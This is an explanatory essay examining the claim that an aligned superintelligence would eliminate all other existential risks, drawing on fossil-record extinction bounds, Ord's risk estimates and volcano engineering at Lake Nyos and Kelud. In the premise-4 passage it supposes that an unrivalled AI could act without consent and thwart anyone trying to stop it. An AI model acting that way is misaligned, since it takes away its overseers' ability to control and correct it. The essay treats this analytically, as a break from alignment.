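# Can an aligned AI reduce all other existential risks, including natural hazards?

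## The claim and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Commonly listed examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Although AI is itself one of these risks, some writers expect that a superintelligence with the right goals would protect humanity from all the others, including natural hazards. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every intellectual field.

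Stephen McAleese stated the idea unusually bluntly in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), his final project for a course on machine-learning safety. He wanted to know whether a later arrival of superintelligence would raise or lower total risk, so he had to consider what happens to risk after it arrives. He thought risk would probably stop building up, either because a catastrophe had already happened or because the AI could prevent every further one. He took the second possibility to follow from definitions. An aligned AI (one that reliably pursues the goals its designers or users intend) would not itself be a source of existential risk, and a superintelligent one would be "powerful enough to eliminate all further risks".

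McAleese added the appeal to definitions after first posting the work online. The original version contained only the statement that the AI could prevent all further existential risks. A commenter who had assessed the project objected that McAleese seemed to assume the risk would fall to zero. The commenter could see a case for a large reduction, but did not find even that obvious. McAleese agreed that he could have explained the point better, and added the sentence about definitions to defend a reduction to zero. In his reply to the commenter, he was more careful and wrote only that risk would fall to a very low level.

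McAleese concluded that the risk would be zero only in his argument from definition, and he made weaker claims elsewhere in the paper. In the abstract he wrote that superintelligence "could reduce most risks". He wrote that an aligned one could "reduce or eliminate" the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions, through protective technologies or space colonies that would outlast the Earth. He expected it to improve humanity's chances of surviving synthetic biology and other dangerous technologies. He also considered a second, unaligned superintelligence possible, and called the danger from it "probably low" once an aligned one exists.

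### The idea before and after 2022

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence would do research far better than any human, and would therefore quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee. His examples included molecular manufacturing, space travel, and weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. He concluded that superintelligence could help humanity "reduce or eliminate other existential risks". The only such risk he discussed in the passage was the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism; he did not mention asteroids or volcanoes. He added that if superintelligence comes first, humanity may avoid the danger from nanotechnology altogether, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both that danger and the danger from superintelligence.

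The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) preferred the same order in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for an Oxford volume on global catastrophes. He called a system with benevolent goals "Friendly AI" and expected that successfully building one would help with nearly any other problem, provided that moving atoms or creative thinking could solve it.

The chapter also explains why anyone would want to reduce risk all the way to zero. Yudkowsky asked the reader to imagine people who never age. They would still eventually die in accidents, and to live a million years they would have to reduce their yearly chance of a fatal accident to almost zero. He thought humanity was in the same position. A species has no fixed lifespan, but a "fairly good" record of avoiding disaster will not be enough for it to survive another million years. He doubted that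 human institutions could do better than fairly good, and looked to smarter-than-human minds to do so.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, he judged the background risk of living in the world before AI to be low compared with the risk of AI's arrival.

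Bostrom's most recent claim is modest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch such a system, Bostrom (2026) wrote that sufficiently advanced AI "could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival", for example by advising on world-scale decisions, helping to avoid war, and defending against new bioweapons. His 2003 claim was already hedged with "could help" and "reduce or eliminate", so the main change is the word "many". He did not assert in either paper that every other existential risk would vanish.

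*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, gives a rough count of how often people make the argument in public. The study used language models to extract the reasoning about AI from episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series with many guests from science and technology. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic. Six chains of reasoning, from five speakers, rested on the idea that superintelligent AI solves humanity's existential threats. Ten speakers gave a different reason for optimism, that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. Only a small minority in this sample made the argument, though one podcast's guest list is not a survey of experts.

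Those five speakers were thinking mostly of human-made threats: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. They concluded that AI is more likely to help humanity avoid self-destruction than to cause it, which is a much weaker claim than McAleese's. Koçak and colleagues also catalogued an argument from four speakers that mentioned natural catastrophes. These speakers expected machines to carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth "even if biological humans die", which would not prevent human extinction.

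### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe differs from a global catastrophe, which does serious harm worldwide but leaves humanity able to recover. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be existential. An eruption that ruined harvests on every continent for two years and killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, provided the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would suffer. Under this scheme, both disasters have global scope but differ in intensity. Food stores that let enough people survive and rebuild after a disaster that would otherwise have caused extinction would therefore succeed in removing an existential risk, even if billions still died.

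Natural risk is existential risk from events that humans do not cause, such as the explosion of a nearby star. Human-made risk is existential risk from human activity or technology, including AI and pathogens engineered to spread.

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at nearly everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. Bostrom also excluded the scientific community because it is not integrated enough to count as a single intellect; for example, nobody can hold a conversation with it. A system that outdid the best physicists, diplomats and engineers, each at their own work, would qualify. The definition compares how well the system thinks with how well humans do, but doesn't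 specify how much of the physical world it can change.

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its designers or users intend. For example, if its owners ask for a vaccine, an aligned system works on the vaccine and does not quietly gather power for some end of its own. This definition does not specify whose goals the AI should pursue. Bostrom warned in 2003 that the makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, and such a system could be perfectly aligned with them.

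Existential risks also differ in how they depend on time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the distinction between state risk and transition risk to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, with some earlier mentions. State risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in an exposed condition. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes once, during the transition to a new condition, and generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The arrival of superintelligence is the standard example. Natural risks are typically state risks, and McAleese also counts nuclear war as one because the danger accumulates for as long as the arsenals exist.

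The arithmetic of state risk is simple. If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An illustrative annual risk of one in a million amounts to about one in 10,000 over a century and about 63% over a million years. McAleese's picture of total risk that stops rising therefore requires an annual risk of exactly zero, because any positive value would keep increasing the total.

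### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the strong claim looks like this:

1. An aligned superintelligence adds no existential risk of its own.
2. For every other existential risk there is a physically possible measure that removes it.
3. The AI would find that measure in time.
4. The AI would have the means and the permission to carry it out.

Conclusion: an aligned superintelligence eliminates all other existential risk.

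Premises 2 to 4 are enough to support the conclusion as it stands. McAleese also needs premise 1, that the AI adds no risk of its own, because his claim concerns total risk. Without that premise, humanity might eliminate every other danger and still be at risk from the AI it built to do so.

He treats premise 1 as true by definition, but it does not follow from the definition of alignment above. A small group could own an AI that serves it faithfully and use it to rule everyone else permanently. The AI would be aligned, but the rest of humanity would have lost its prospects forever. In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, seven speakers feared this kind of AI-backed concentration of power, while five expected AI to solve the other threats. One can repair the premise by including good goals in the definition, as Bostrom did when he asked for a "philanthropic" superintelligence. The premise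 is then true by definition, but the difficulty is whether anyone can build such an AI.

The existence of an AI could lead to war even if its goals were good. Another commenter on McAleese's paper pointed out that governments whose interests clashed with the AI's would have a strong incentive to go to war against it, especially if it were only moderately superhuman. McAleese agreed that the risk of conflict could rise around the time the AI arrived.

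Premise 2, that every risk has some measure that would remove it, depends on facts about volcanoes, stars and viruses, so no definition of intelligence can establish it. This is why "powerful enough" does not follow from "superintelligent". A chess program that is better than every human player can still lose from a hopeless position, because no available move wins. Similarly, an AI could surpass every human scientist and still face a hazard that nothing physically possible would remove. Yudkowsky concedes this in his condition about moving atoms and creative thinking.

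Superior intelligence supports premise 3, that the AI finds the measure in time, more than it supports the other premises. But a state risk such as an eruption could occur the year after the AI arrives as easily as ten thousand years later. The claim therefore requires protection to be ready before the hazard occurs, and the AI's speed of thought is only one of the factors that determine when protection would be ready.

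Premise 4 covers factories, rockets, money and consent. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to thwart anyone who tried to stop it. Such an AI could act without permission, but an aligned one would not do so if the people whose goals it pursues wanted it to act only with their consent. If they refused a measure, it would not carry out that measure, and the risk would remain. If it acted anyway, it would no longer reliably do what they intend, as alignment requires, and the reason for calling it safe would no longer hold. A defender of the strong claim can assume that these people would always agree, or that they would hand over the decision in advance, but either assumption is about politics and does not follow from the AI's intelligence.

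The claim that an aligned superintelligence reduces most other existential risks is much weaker than the strong claim. For most of the risks, some measure must exist that lowers the probability of the catastrophe or the harm it does. The AI must find such measures sooner or more often than people would without it, and somebody must carry out enough of them to make a difference. Partial success counts. Late success also counts, because a state risk that falls in year 50 is lower in every year after that. A hazard that nobody can stop would refute the strong claim but not this one. For total risk to fall as well, the AI must add less risk than it removes.

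Invented numbers can illustrate how far apart the two claims are. Suppose there are ten other existential risks, and for each of them premises 2, 3 and 4 each have a 90% chance of holding, independently of one another. The AI then has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of eliminating any given risk. The chance that it eliminates all ten is about 4%, while the chance that it eliminates at least six is about 89%. Assuming independence makes the 4% too low, since a single AI with ample means and broad consent would have them for many hazards at once. But means and consent would not help with a hazard that no measure can remove. If one of the ten is such a hazard, the chance of eliminating them all is zero, while the chance of eliminating at least six is still about 79%.

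## How likely natural extinction is

A natural hazard that nothing could stop would refute the strong claim. How much this matters in practice depends on how likely natural hazards are to kill everyone. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, because humans have not yet gone extinct. Adding up the risks from known hazards leaves out any that scientists have yet to discover. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead used how long humans have already survived to estimate how high the total risk could be.

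### The survival record

Suppose that all natural hazards together have the same small probability m of causing human extinction in any year. The chance of surviving t years is then very nearly

e^(−mt).

This is the earlier state-risk formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, in a form that is easier to rearrange. If m were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are roughly 195,000 years old, so humans have lasted about that long. Either m is much lower than 1 in 10,000, or early humans were extremely lucky.

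To get a bound, one has to decide how much luck is too much to believe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each value of m with a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year, at which 200,000 years of survival is almost certain. For their strictest test they rejected a value only if it made the record less than a millionth as likely as the low rate does. The cut-off is the m for which e^(−200,000m) equals one in a million:

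m = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 14,000 a year. If the threshold is one in ten instead, the same steps give

m = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 2.3 / 200,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 87,000 a year. They were nearly certain that the true rate lies below the first figure and modestly confident that it lies below the second.

A longer record lowers the bound in proportion. At the one-in-ten threshold, the bound on annual extinction risk is 1 in 137,000 if the record starts with a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old, and 1 in 870,000 if it starts with the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago. The risk to a single species such as *Homo sapiens* could be higher than the risk to the whole genus, which survived while species within it died out. These include *Homo habilis*, which lasted about 700,000 years, and *Homo erectus*, which lasted more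 than 1.7 million.

All of these numbers are upper bounds, and a rate of 1 in a billion a year would fit the record even better than 1 in a million. The thresholds are not the probability that the bound is wrong, since someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate should be less confident in the bound than someone without them.

The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If humans are even roughly typical, the true annual rate is probably much nearer to 1 in a million than to 1 in 14,000. It may be lower still, because humans are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything.

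### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Only a species that has survived can examine its own survival record. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the host Robert Wiblin imagined thousands of planets with humans on them. Even if the planets are so dangerous that people survive on only a few, those survivors will look at their past and conclude that the risk is low. If science takes hundreds of thousands of years to develop, everyone able to date a fossil will find a long record, however high the risk, so they cannot estimate the risk from the record's length.

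Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by adding a second event to the model, the moment humans become able to make scientific observations. They asked how likely a 200,000-year survival record is, given that humans gained this ability before going extinct. The answer depends on what determines when humans gain it, so they tried four versions of the model.

In the simplest model, the breakthrough has the same small chance of happening every year, as it might if language began with a chance mutation. The bias is slight, even if the expected wait is billions of years. The likelihood of the record rises only from e^(−mt) to (1 + mt)e^(−mt), which moves the strict bound from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 and the other from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000.

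The reason is that when the extinction rate is high, lineages rarely survive long enough to develop science late. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. Almost every lineage dies out before developing science, and the rare exceptions develop it after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would find that their lineage had survived for about 1,000 years. A survival record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising to them, and would still be evidence that the extinction rate is low.

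The second version makes the breakthrough more likely as time passes, for instance because populations grow. The third requires several steps in sequence. Both behave much like the first unless the likelihood rises very steeply or there are very many steps. In the example just given, two steps would make the survivors' record about 2,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the third version needs around 16 slow steps to produce an expected record of about 200,000 years. The chance of science arising in the first 100,000 years would then be less than 0.02%.

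The bound fails only in the fourth version, where science always takes a fixed time τ to develop. Any species with scientists must then have survived at least τ years, so only the years after τ are evidence about the risk, and the likelihood becomes e^(−m(t − τ)). If τ is 195,000 years, the useful record is 5,000 years long. A species facing a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would have a 61% chance of surviving those 5,000 years, so the record could not rule out that risk.

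Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed schedule implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving this long would have been the 1 in 485 million calculated above (they give 1 in 200 million, which doesn't affect the argument). Science developing within ten thousand years of the first modern humans may be very unlikely, but they think it overconfident to call it less likely than surviving this long at that risk. They also cite archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This gap of more than 100,000 years between human populations suggests that cultural development did not follow a fixed schedule.

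That evidence is indirect, since art is not science. Science probably required settled civilisation, and Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that the favourable climate of the last 10,000 years may have been crucial for the rise of civilisation. If so, the climate partly determined when science could appear. But *Homo sapiens* already existed during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, so science could have appeared much sooner even if it depended on the climate.

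Evidence that depends less on human survival provides stronger support. If Earth were very dangerous and humans had just been lucky, other species and the geological record should show signs of that danger. But the mammal extinction rates above are low, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

### Ord's estimates

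The philosopher Toby Ord also estimated each risk separately in *The Precipice* (2020). His figures are for existential catastrophe, not extinction alone, over the hundred years from 2020. Aird (2020) reproduces them in a database of published risk estimates.

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| **Natural** | |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
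| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| *All natural risk* | *1 in 10,000* |
| **Human-made, in Ord's classification** | |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
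| *All human-made risk* | *1 in 6* |

A 1 in 10,000 risk of natural extinction per century is about one in a million per year. This is consistent with the survival record, since humans would have had about an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years at that rate.

In the table, the risks other than AI add up to about 1 in 11 for the century, and natural hazards make up roughly 1/900 of that total. An AI that removed every natural risk and nothing else would therefore barely change the total, whereas eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics alone would reduce it by more than a third.

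Ord presented the numbers as his own judgements. He told 80,000 Hours that the science in the book would not compel readers to accept them, but that it would have been almost irresponsible to write about the risks without saying how large he thought they were. The estimates account for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If humanity mostly kept ignoring the dangers, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. His later lecture, *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024), updated only some of the human-made risks. He thought the danger from climate change was falling and the danger from nuclear war had risen.

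In the caption to his table, Ord wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* called this surprisingly precise for this subject. Aird also lists Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 estimates of the chance that a hazard ends human life or permanently destroys civilisation within a century. For impacts they gave about 1 in 770,000, close to Ord's figure. For supervolcanoes they gave about 1 in 3.3 million, some 300 times lower than his, which supports Aird's doubt. Eruptions account for nearly all of Ord's natural total, so the total depends on its least settled number. With Pamlin and Armstrong's figures, impacts and eruptions together come to only about 1 in 600,000.

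### Large eruptions and the evidence from Toba

Ord put the chance of a supereruption, which throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, at about 1 in 200 a century. His estimate of the existential risk from supereruptions, 1 in 10,000 a century, therefore implies that about one in 50 would be an existential catastrophe. Humanity's survival record allows a rough check. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a recent estimate that supereruptions happen every 17,000 years on average. At that rate, if the annual risk of extinction is below 1 in 87,000, at most about one supereruption in five can be fatal to the species. If the risk is below 1 in 870,000, the limit is one in 50. But an older estimate is that supereruptions happen only once every 1.1 million years, in which case the survival record hardly limits how deadly each one is.

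The best direct evidence comes from the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. It was the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years and threw out about ten times the minimum mass for a supereruption. In the 1990s, researchers saw apparent signs in human DNA of a sharp fall in population at about the same time, and proposed that Toba had nearly wiped humans out. A 2009 climate model that produced global cooling of 8 to 17 °C seemed to support them.

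Later work has made a near-extinction look unlikely. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the dates of the eruption and the population decline do not quite match. Sediments from Lake Malawi contain Toba's ash but no sign of a severe volcanic winter in East Africa, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Baum also cites evidence that hominins survived in India, much closer to the volcano, and a 2021 model in which inhabited parts of Africa cooled by less than 4 °C. Some doubt remains because climate records that average over decades could miss a few terrible years, and a population that recovered quickly might leave little trace of its losses.

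A catastrophe that nearly killed all humans should have hit other great apes too, but most of their populations did not shrink at the time. Eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans are possible exceptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also take this as evidence against survivorship bias, because human scientists would exist today whether or not other ape populations had shrunk.

*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review from Cambridge University Press, reaches a similar view of Toba and reports that volcanologists remain sceptical that any single eruption could cause human extinction. If they are right, even one in 50 is too high. The review treats flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that last hundreds of thousands of years, as a more plausible danger. They probably contributed to three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

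The review puts the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will strike Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Most such asteroids are far smaller than the ten-kilometre one that probably killed the dinosaurs, and some researchers think a few human populations would survive even an impact of that size. A star explodes close enough to Earth to do serious damage about once every 250 to 500 million years. The review concludes that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely.

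### A more fragile civilisation

Humanity's survival record puts an upper limit on today's risk only if that risk is no higher than it was for early humans. Baum doubts this. He accepts that most natural hazards have hardly changed in 200,000 years, but humanity has changed a great deal. The harm a hazard does depends on whom it reaches and how vulnerable they are, and modern societies rely on power grids and global supply chains, which hunter-gatherers did not need.

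Solar storms are Baum's clearest case. In 1859 one disrupted the telegraph network, and estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. *Homo sapiens* has therefore lived through an estimated 400 to 2,000 of them, nearly all without any harm. That record is no evidence of how a civilisation that runs on electricity would fare. Baum notes that existing studies predict large economic losses but not collapse, although nobody has examined that possibility directly.

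Pandemics are harder to judge. A lethal disease might once have killed an isolated group and left no trace for archaeologists, whereas travel could now carry it everywhere, though modern medicine reduces the danger. Ord therefore left naturally arising pandemics out of his natural total, although they count as natural risk here as long as humans do not cause them. Including them would double his figure to about 1 in 5,000. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction, since the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

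Ord thinks that humanity has become more robust overall. He told 80,000 Hours that humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, so a disaster on that continent could have reached them all. Humans now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops. Baum grants that some risks have probably fallen for such reasons. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Ord is mainly discussing whether anyone would survive, while Baum is mainly concerned with civilisation.

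The bound remains good evidence about extinction. Baum agrees that the long record makes a frequent natural hazard that nobody could survive improbable, even one that scientists have not yet discovered. Unsurvivable hazards are the most troublesome for the strong claim, and they may exist, but they must be rare.

The bound is much weaker for collapse, because civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. Even if that whole period counts as a single unbroken record, the one-in-ten threshold gives an annual ceiling of about 1 in 4,300. For 250 years of industrial society the ceiling is about 1 in 110, which is too high to be reassuring. However, Bostrom and Ord both expect survivors to recover in most cases. Baum is less optimistic, and no advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is no precedent to test these views against.

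Modern conditions could also raise the risk of extinction itself above the bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern life must have made it between 14 and 870 times more dangerous, depending on the bound used. Most of the danger would then come from how people live, which they can change without having to prevent the disease from emerging. Baum recommends stronger infrastructure, more local self-sufficiency and contingency plans, all of which would also help against human-made disasters.

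## Reducing a risk and eliminating it

Humanity can survive a disaster that it fails to prevent. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, as when a spacecraft deflects an asteroid. Response stops a catastrophe that has begun from becoming global, for example by containing an outbreak in one region. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction, which requires that some people survive and are able to recover. Response and resilience together make up mitigation, which reduces the harm from an event that happens.

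A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers. The probability of this over a given period is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened, and e is the probability that everyone dies out, given that it has become global.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that one catastrophe in five becomes global, and that one global catastrophe in 1,000 ends in extinction. Then the chance that the disease causes extinction, p, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000. Halving any of the three factors lowers p to 1 in 100,000. But taking five percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe (c) halves p, while taking five points off the chance that it becomes global (g) reduces p by only a quarter.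 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve most often with the money they have.

The best layer to strengthen depends on the hazard. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 1 and spending on response achieves little compared with spending on deflection and secure food supplies. An epidemic starts small and grows, which gives people time to contain it. A deadly gamma-ray burst that struck the whole planet could leave no refuge, in which case resilience on Earth would help little. With a large enough budget, strengthening every layer usually makes sense, because the first improvements to each tend to be the cheapest.

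If any one factor is zero, p is zero. This supports the second premise of the strong claim, because guaranteed survival and recovery would eliminate a risk just as prevention would. But repeatedly halving a factor never brings it to zero. The formula also covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes such as a permanent tyranny.

### Lake Nyos and Kelud

*The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani, 2023) describes an attempt to prevent one volcanic hazard and an attempt to mitigate another. Both hazards were too local to threaten humanity as a whole, but engineers worked on them for decades, long enough to show how well each kind of protection lasts.

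Lake Nyos fills a volcanic crater in Cameroon. Springs about 200 metres down feed carbon dioxide into it, and the weight of the water keeps the gas dissolved, much as the cap on a soda bottle does. In August 1986 something disturbed the deep water, perhaps a rockfall or a surface layer chilled by rain. The gas came out of solution, and a cloud heavier than air flowed down the valleys and suffocated more than 1,700 people.

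Scientists responded by running pipes down to the deep water. According to *From under Lake Nyos*, an article on the European Geosciences Union (EGU) blog, a pump is needed only to start the flow. As water rises through the pipe, the pressure on it falls and bubbles form. The mixture is much lighter than the surrounding water, so it keeps rising without power and shoots out as a fountain.

Uncontrolled siphoning could have overturned the lake and set off the eruption it was meant to prevent. Experts thought this unlikely because engineers had extracted gas from Lake Kivu, in central Africa, in the 1960s without causing an eruption. Work at Nyos began with a garden hose and expanded slowly. Kling, Evans and colleagues (2005), in *Degassing Lakes Nyos and Monoun*, calculated that the single pipe then in Nyos would remove only about a quarter of the remaining gas by 2015, and called for more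 pipes. By 2018, according to Cassidy and colleagues, engineers had fully degassed Nyos and nearby Lake Monoun, where a smaller gas eruption had occurred in 1984.

This prevention worked, but it needs upkeep. The springs still feed carbon dioxide into Nyos. According to *Final step of the 32-year Lake Nyos degassing adventure* (2020), one pipe running continuously can release the gas as fast as it arrives. If that pipe failed and nobody replaced it, the gas would build up again.

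Kelud, a volcano in Indonesia, also has a crater lake. When it erupted in 1919, the water mixed with volcanic debris and rushed downhill as mudflows that killed more than 5,000 people. Nobody could stop the volcano from erupting, so engineers drilled tunnels through the crater wall to drain the lake, and finished them in 1926. By the next eruption, in 1951, the lake held 90% less water. The mudflows were smaller and did not travel as far, which probably saved many lives.

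The 1951 eruption also blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater, and a large lake formed again. Mudflows from the next eruption, in 1966, killed 300 people according to Cassidy and colleagues, or 208 according to a list from Massey University in New Zealand. Engineers then built a new set of tunnels, according to the American Geophysical Union's landslide blog (AGU, 2020). The first tunnels had reduced the effects of the 1951 eruption, but that eruption destroyed them, and the volcano could still erupt as before.

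A superintelligence might well be better than people at maintaining pipes and tunnels for thousands of years. But the protection would last only as long as the AI, or whoever took over from it, kept maintaining them.

### How small a risk has to be

Protection has to last because state risk keeps accumulating. If the risk is one in a million a year, roughly Ord's figure for natural hazards, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a million years. Cutting the risk tenfold raises that chance to 90%, but the chance of surviving ten million years is still only 37%.

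| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 1 million years | 10 million years | 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the annual risk of extinction from natural hazards tenfold lets humanity last ten times as long with the same odds of survival. If the risk starts at one in a million per year, the cut lowers the chance of extinction over a century from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, so eliminating the risk entirely would add little. Over 100 million years, however, the same cut still leaves humanity almost no chance of survival. The difference between reducing natural risk and eliminating it therefore matters mainly to people who care about the very distant future.

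Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out what it would take to survive indefinitely. Their model concerns catastrophes caused by technology, but the mathematics applies to any state risk. The chance that a catastrophe never happens is

e^(−R),

where R is the sum of the annual risks over all future years. (Strictly, the model adds up a continuously changing rate, but for small annual risks the result is almost the same.) A constant annual risk, however small, makes R infinite and the chance of surviving forever zero. The chance is positive only if R is finite, so the annual risk has to fall towards zero, and fall fast enough.

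Suppose the annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every century. The first century adds 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, to R, the second adds 0.05, the third 0.025, and so on, so R never exceeds 0.2. Humanity's chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, even though every year carries some risk. If the halving stops after ten rounds, the annual risk stays at about one in a million and extinction is again certain in the long run.

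A risk can also keep falling, but too slowly. If it is 1 in 1,000 a year in the first century, 1 in 2,000 in the second, 1 in 3,000 in the third and so on, R grows without limit. Humanity would have about a 38% chance of lasting a million years, and that chance would approach zero over longer periods.

A defender of the strong claim could therefore accept a risk slightly above the zero that McAleese calls for. If an AI kept lowering the annual risk fast enough, the total risk over time would keep rising but stay below a fixed ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why human-made risk might keep falling. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The model leaves out natural hazards, and a "long future" in it ends with a natural catastrophe. Wealth will not make asteroid impacts and eruptions steadily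 less frequent, so defences against them would have to keep improving forever.

Eliminating most hazards can reduce the total risk less than partly reducing all of them. Suppose five hazards each carry an annual risk of 1 in 5 million, for a total of one in a million. If an AI eliminates four of them but the fifth remains unchanged, the total falls fivefold. The chance of surviving a million years rises from 37% to 82%, but the chance of surviving five million years is only 37%. Cutting all five risks tenfold would reduce the total tenfold.

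The three lakes are an example of how removing some hazards can leave the largest one. Nyos and Monoun are now stable, but Lake Kivu is still dangerous. It is more than 2,000 times larger than Nyos, and more than two million people live on its shores. Companies are extracting its methane for electricity, which EGU expects to lower the danger.

### Hazards that nobody has identified

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken every available measure. Part of it comes from unidentified hazards, and the gas in Lake Nyos was one until the 1980s. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* recounts that the evidence in 1986 at first pointed to an ordinary volcanic eruption. Witnesses had heard an explosion and smelled sulphur, and many of the dead had what looked like burns. Geologists worked out the real cause within months, but before the disaster nobody had known to install a pipe to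 release the gas.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based their bound on humanity's survival record, so it already covers unidentified natural hazards, but new technologies have no such record. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "unseen risk" for cases where a small group starts a new activity without realising that it could do enormous harm. They list high-energy physics experiments, nanotechnology and advanced AI as possible sources. A superintelligence might foresee such dangers better than people do, but it might also create more of them if it develops new technologies as quickly as Bostrom expected.

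A quiet period after an aligned AI arrives would be weak evidence that it had eliminated all other existential risks. Suppose humanity lives for 1,000 years with a new set of technologies and no catastrophe occurs. The one-in-ten threshold used for the fossil record would give an upper bound on the annual risk of ln(10) / 1,000, or about 1 in 430. The true risk might be far lower, but showing that would require other evidence, such as an understanding of how the technologies work.

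Prevention usually requires knowing what to prevent. Resilience requires less knowledge, since stored food can feed people whether an asteroid or an unknown process has ruined the harvest. But *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different regions would fare in seven kinds of global disaster, including nuclear war, pandemics and large eruptions, found no place on Earth resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation. Settlements beyond Earth might protect against some disasters that reach the whole planet.

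### When the defences fail together

The product formula remains correct when the layers depend on one another, because g and e are conditional probabilities. But multiplying failure rates estimated for each layer on its own understates the risk if one event can disable several layers.

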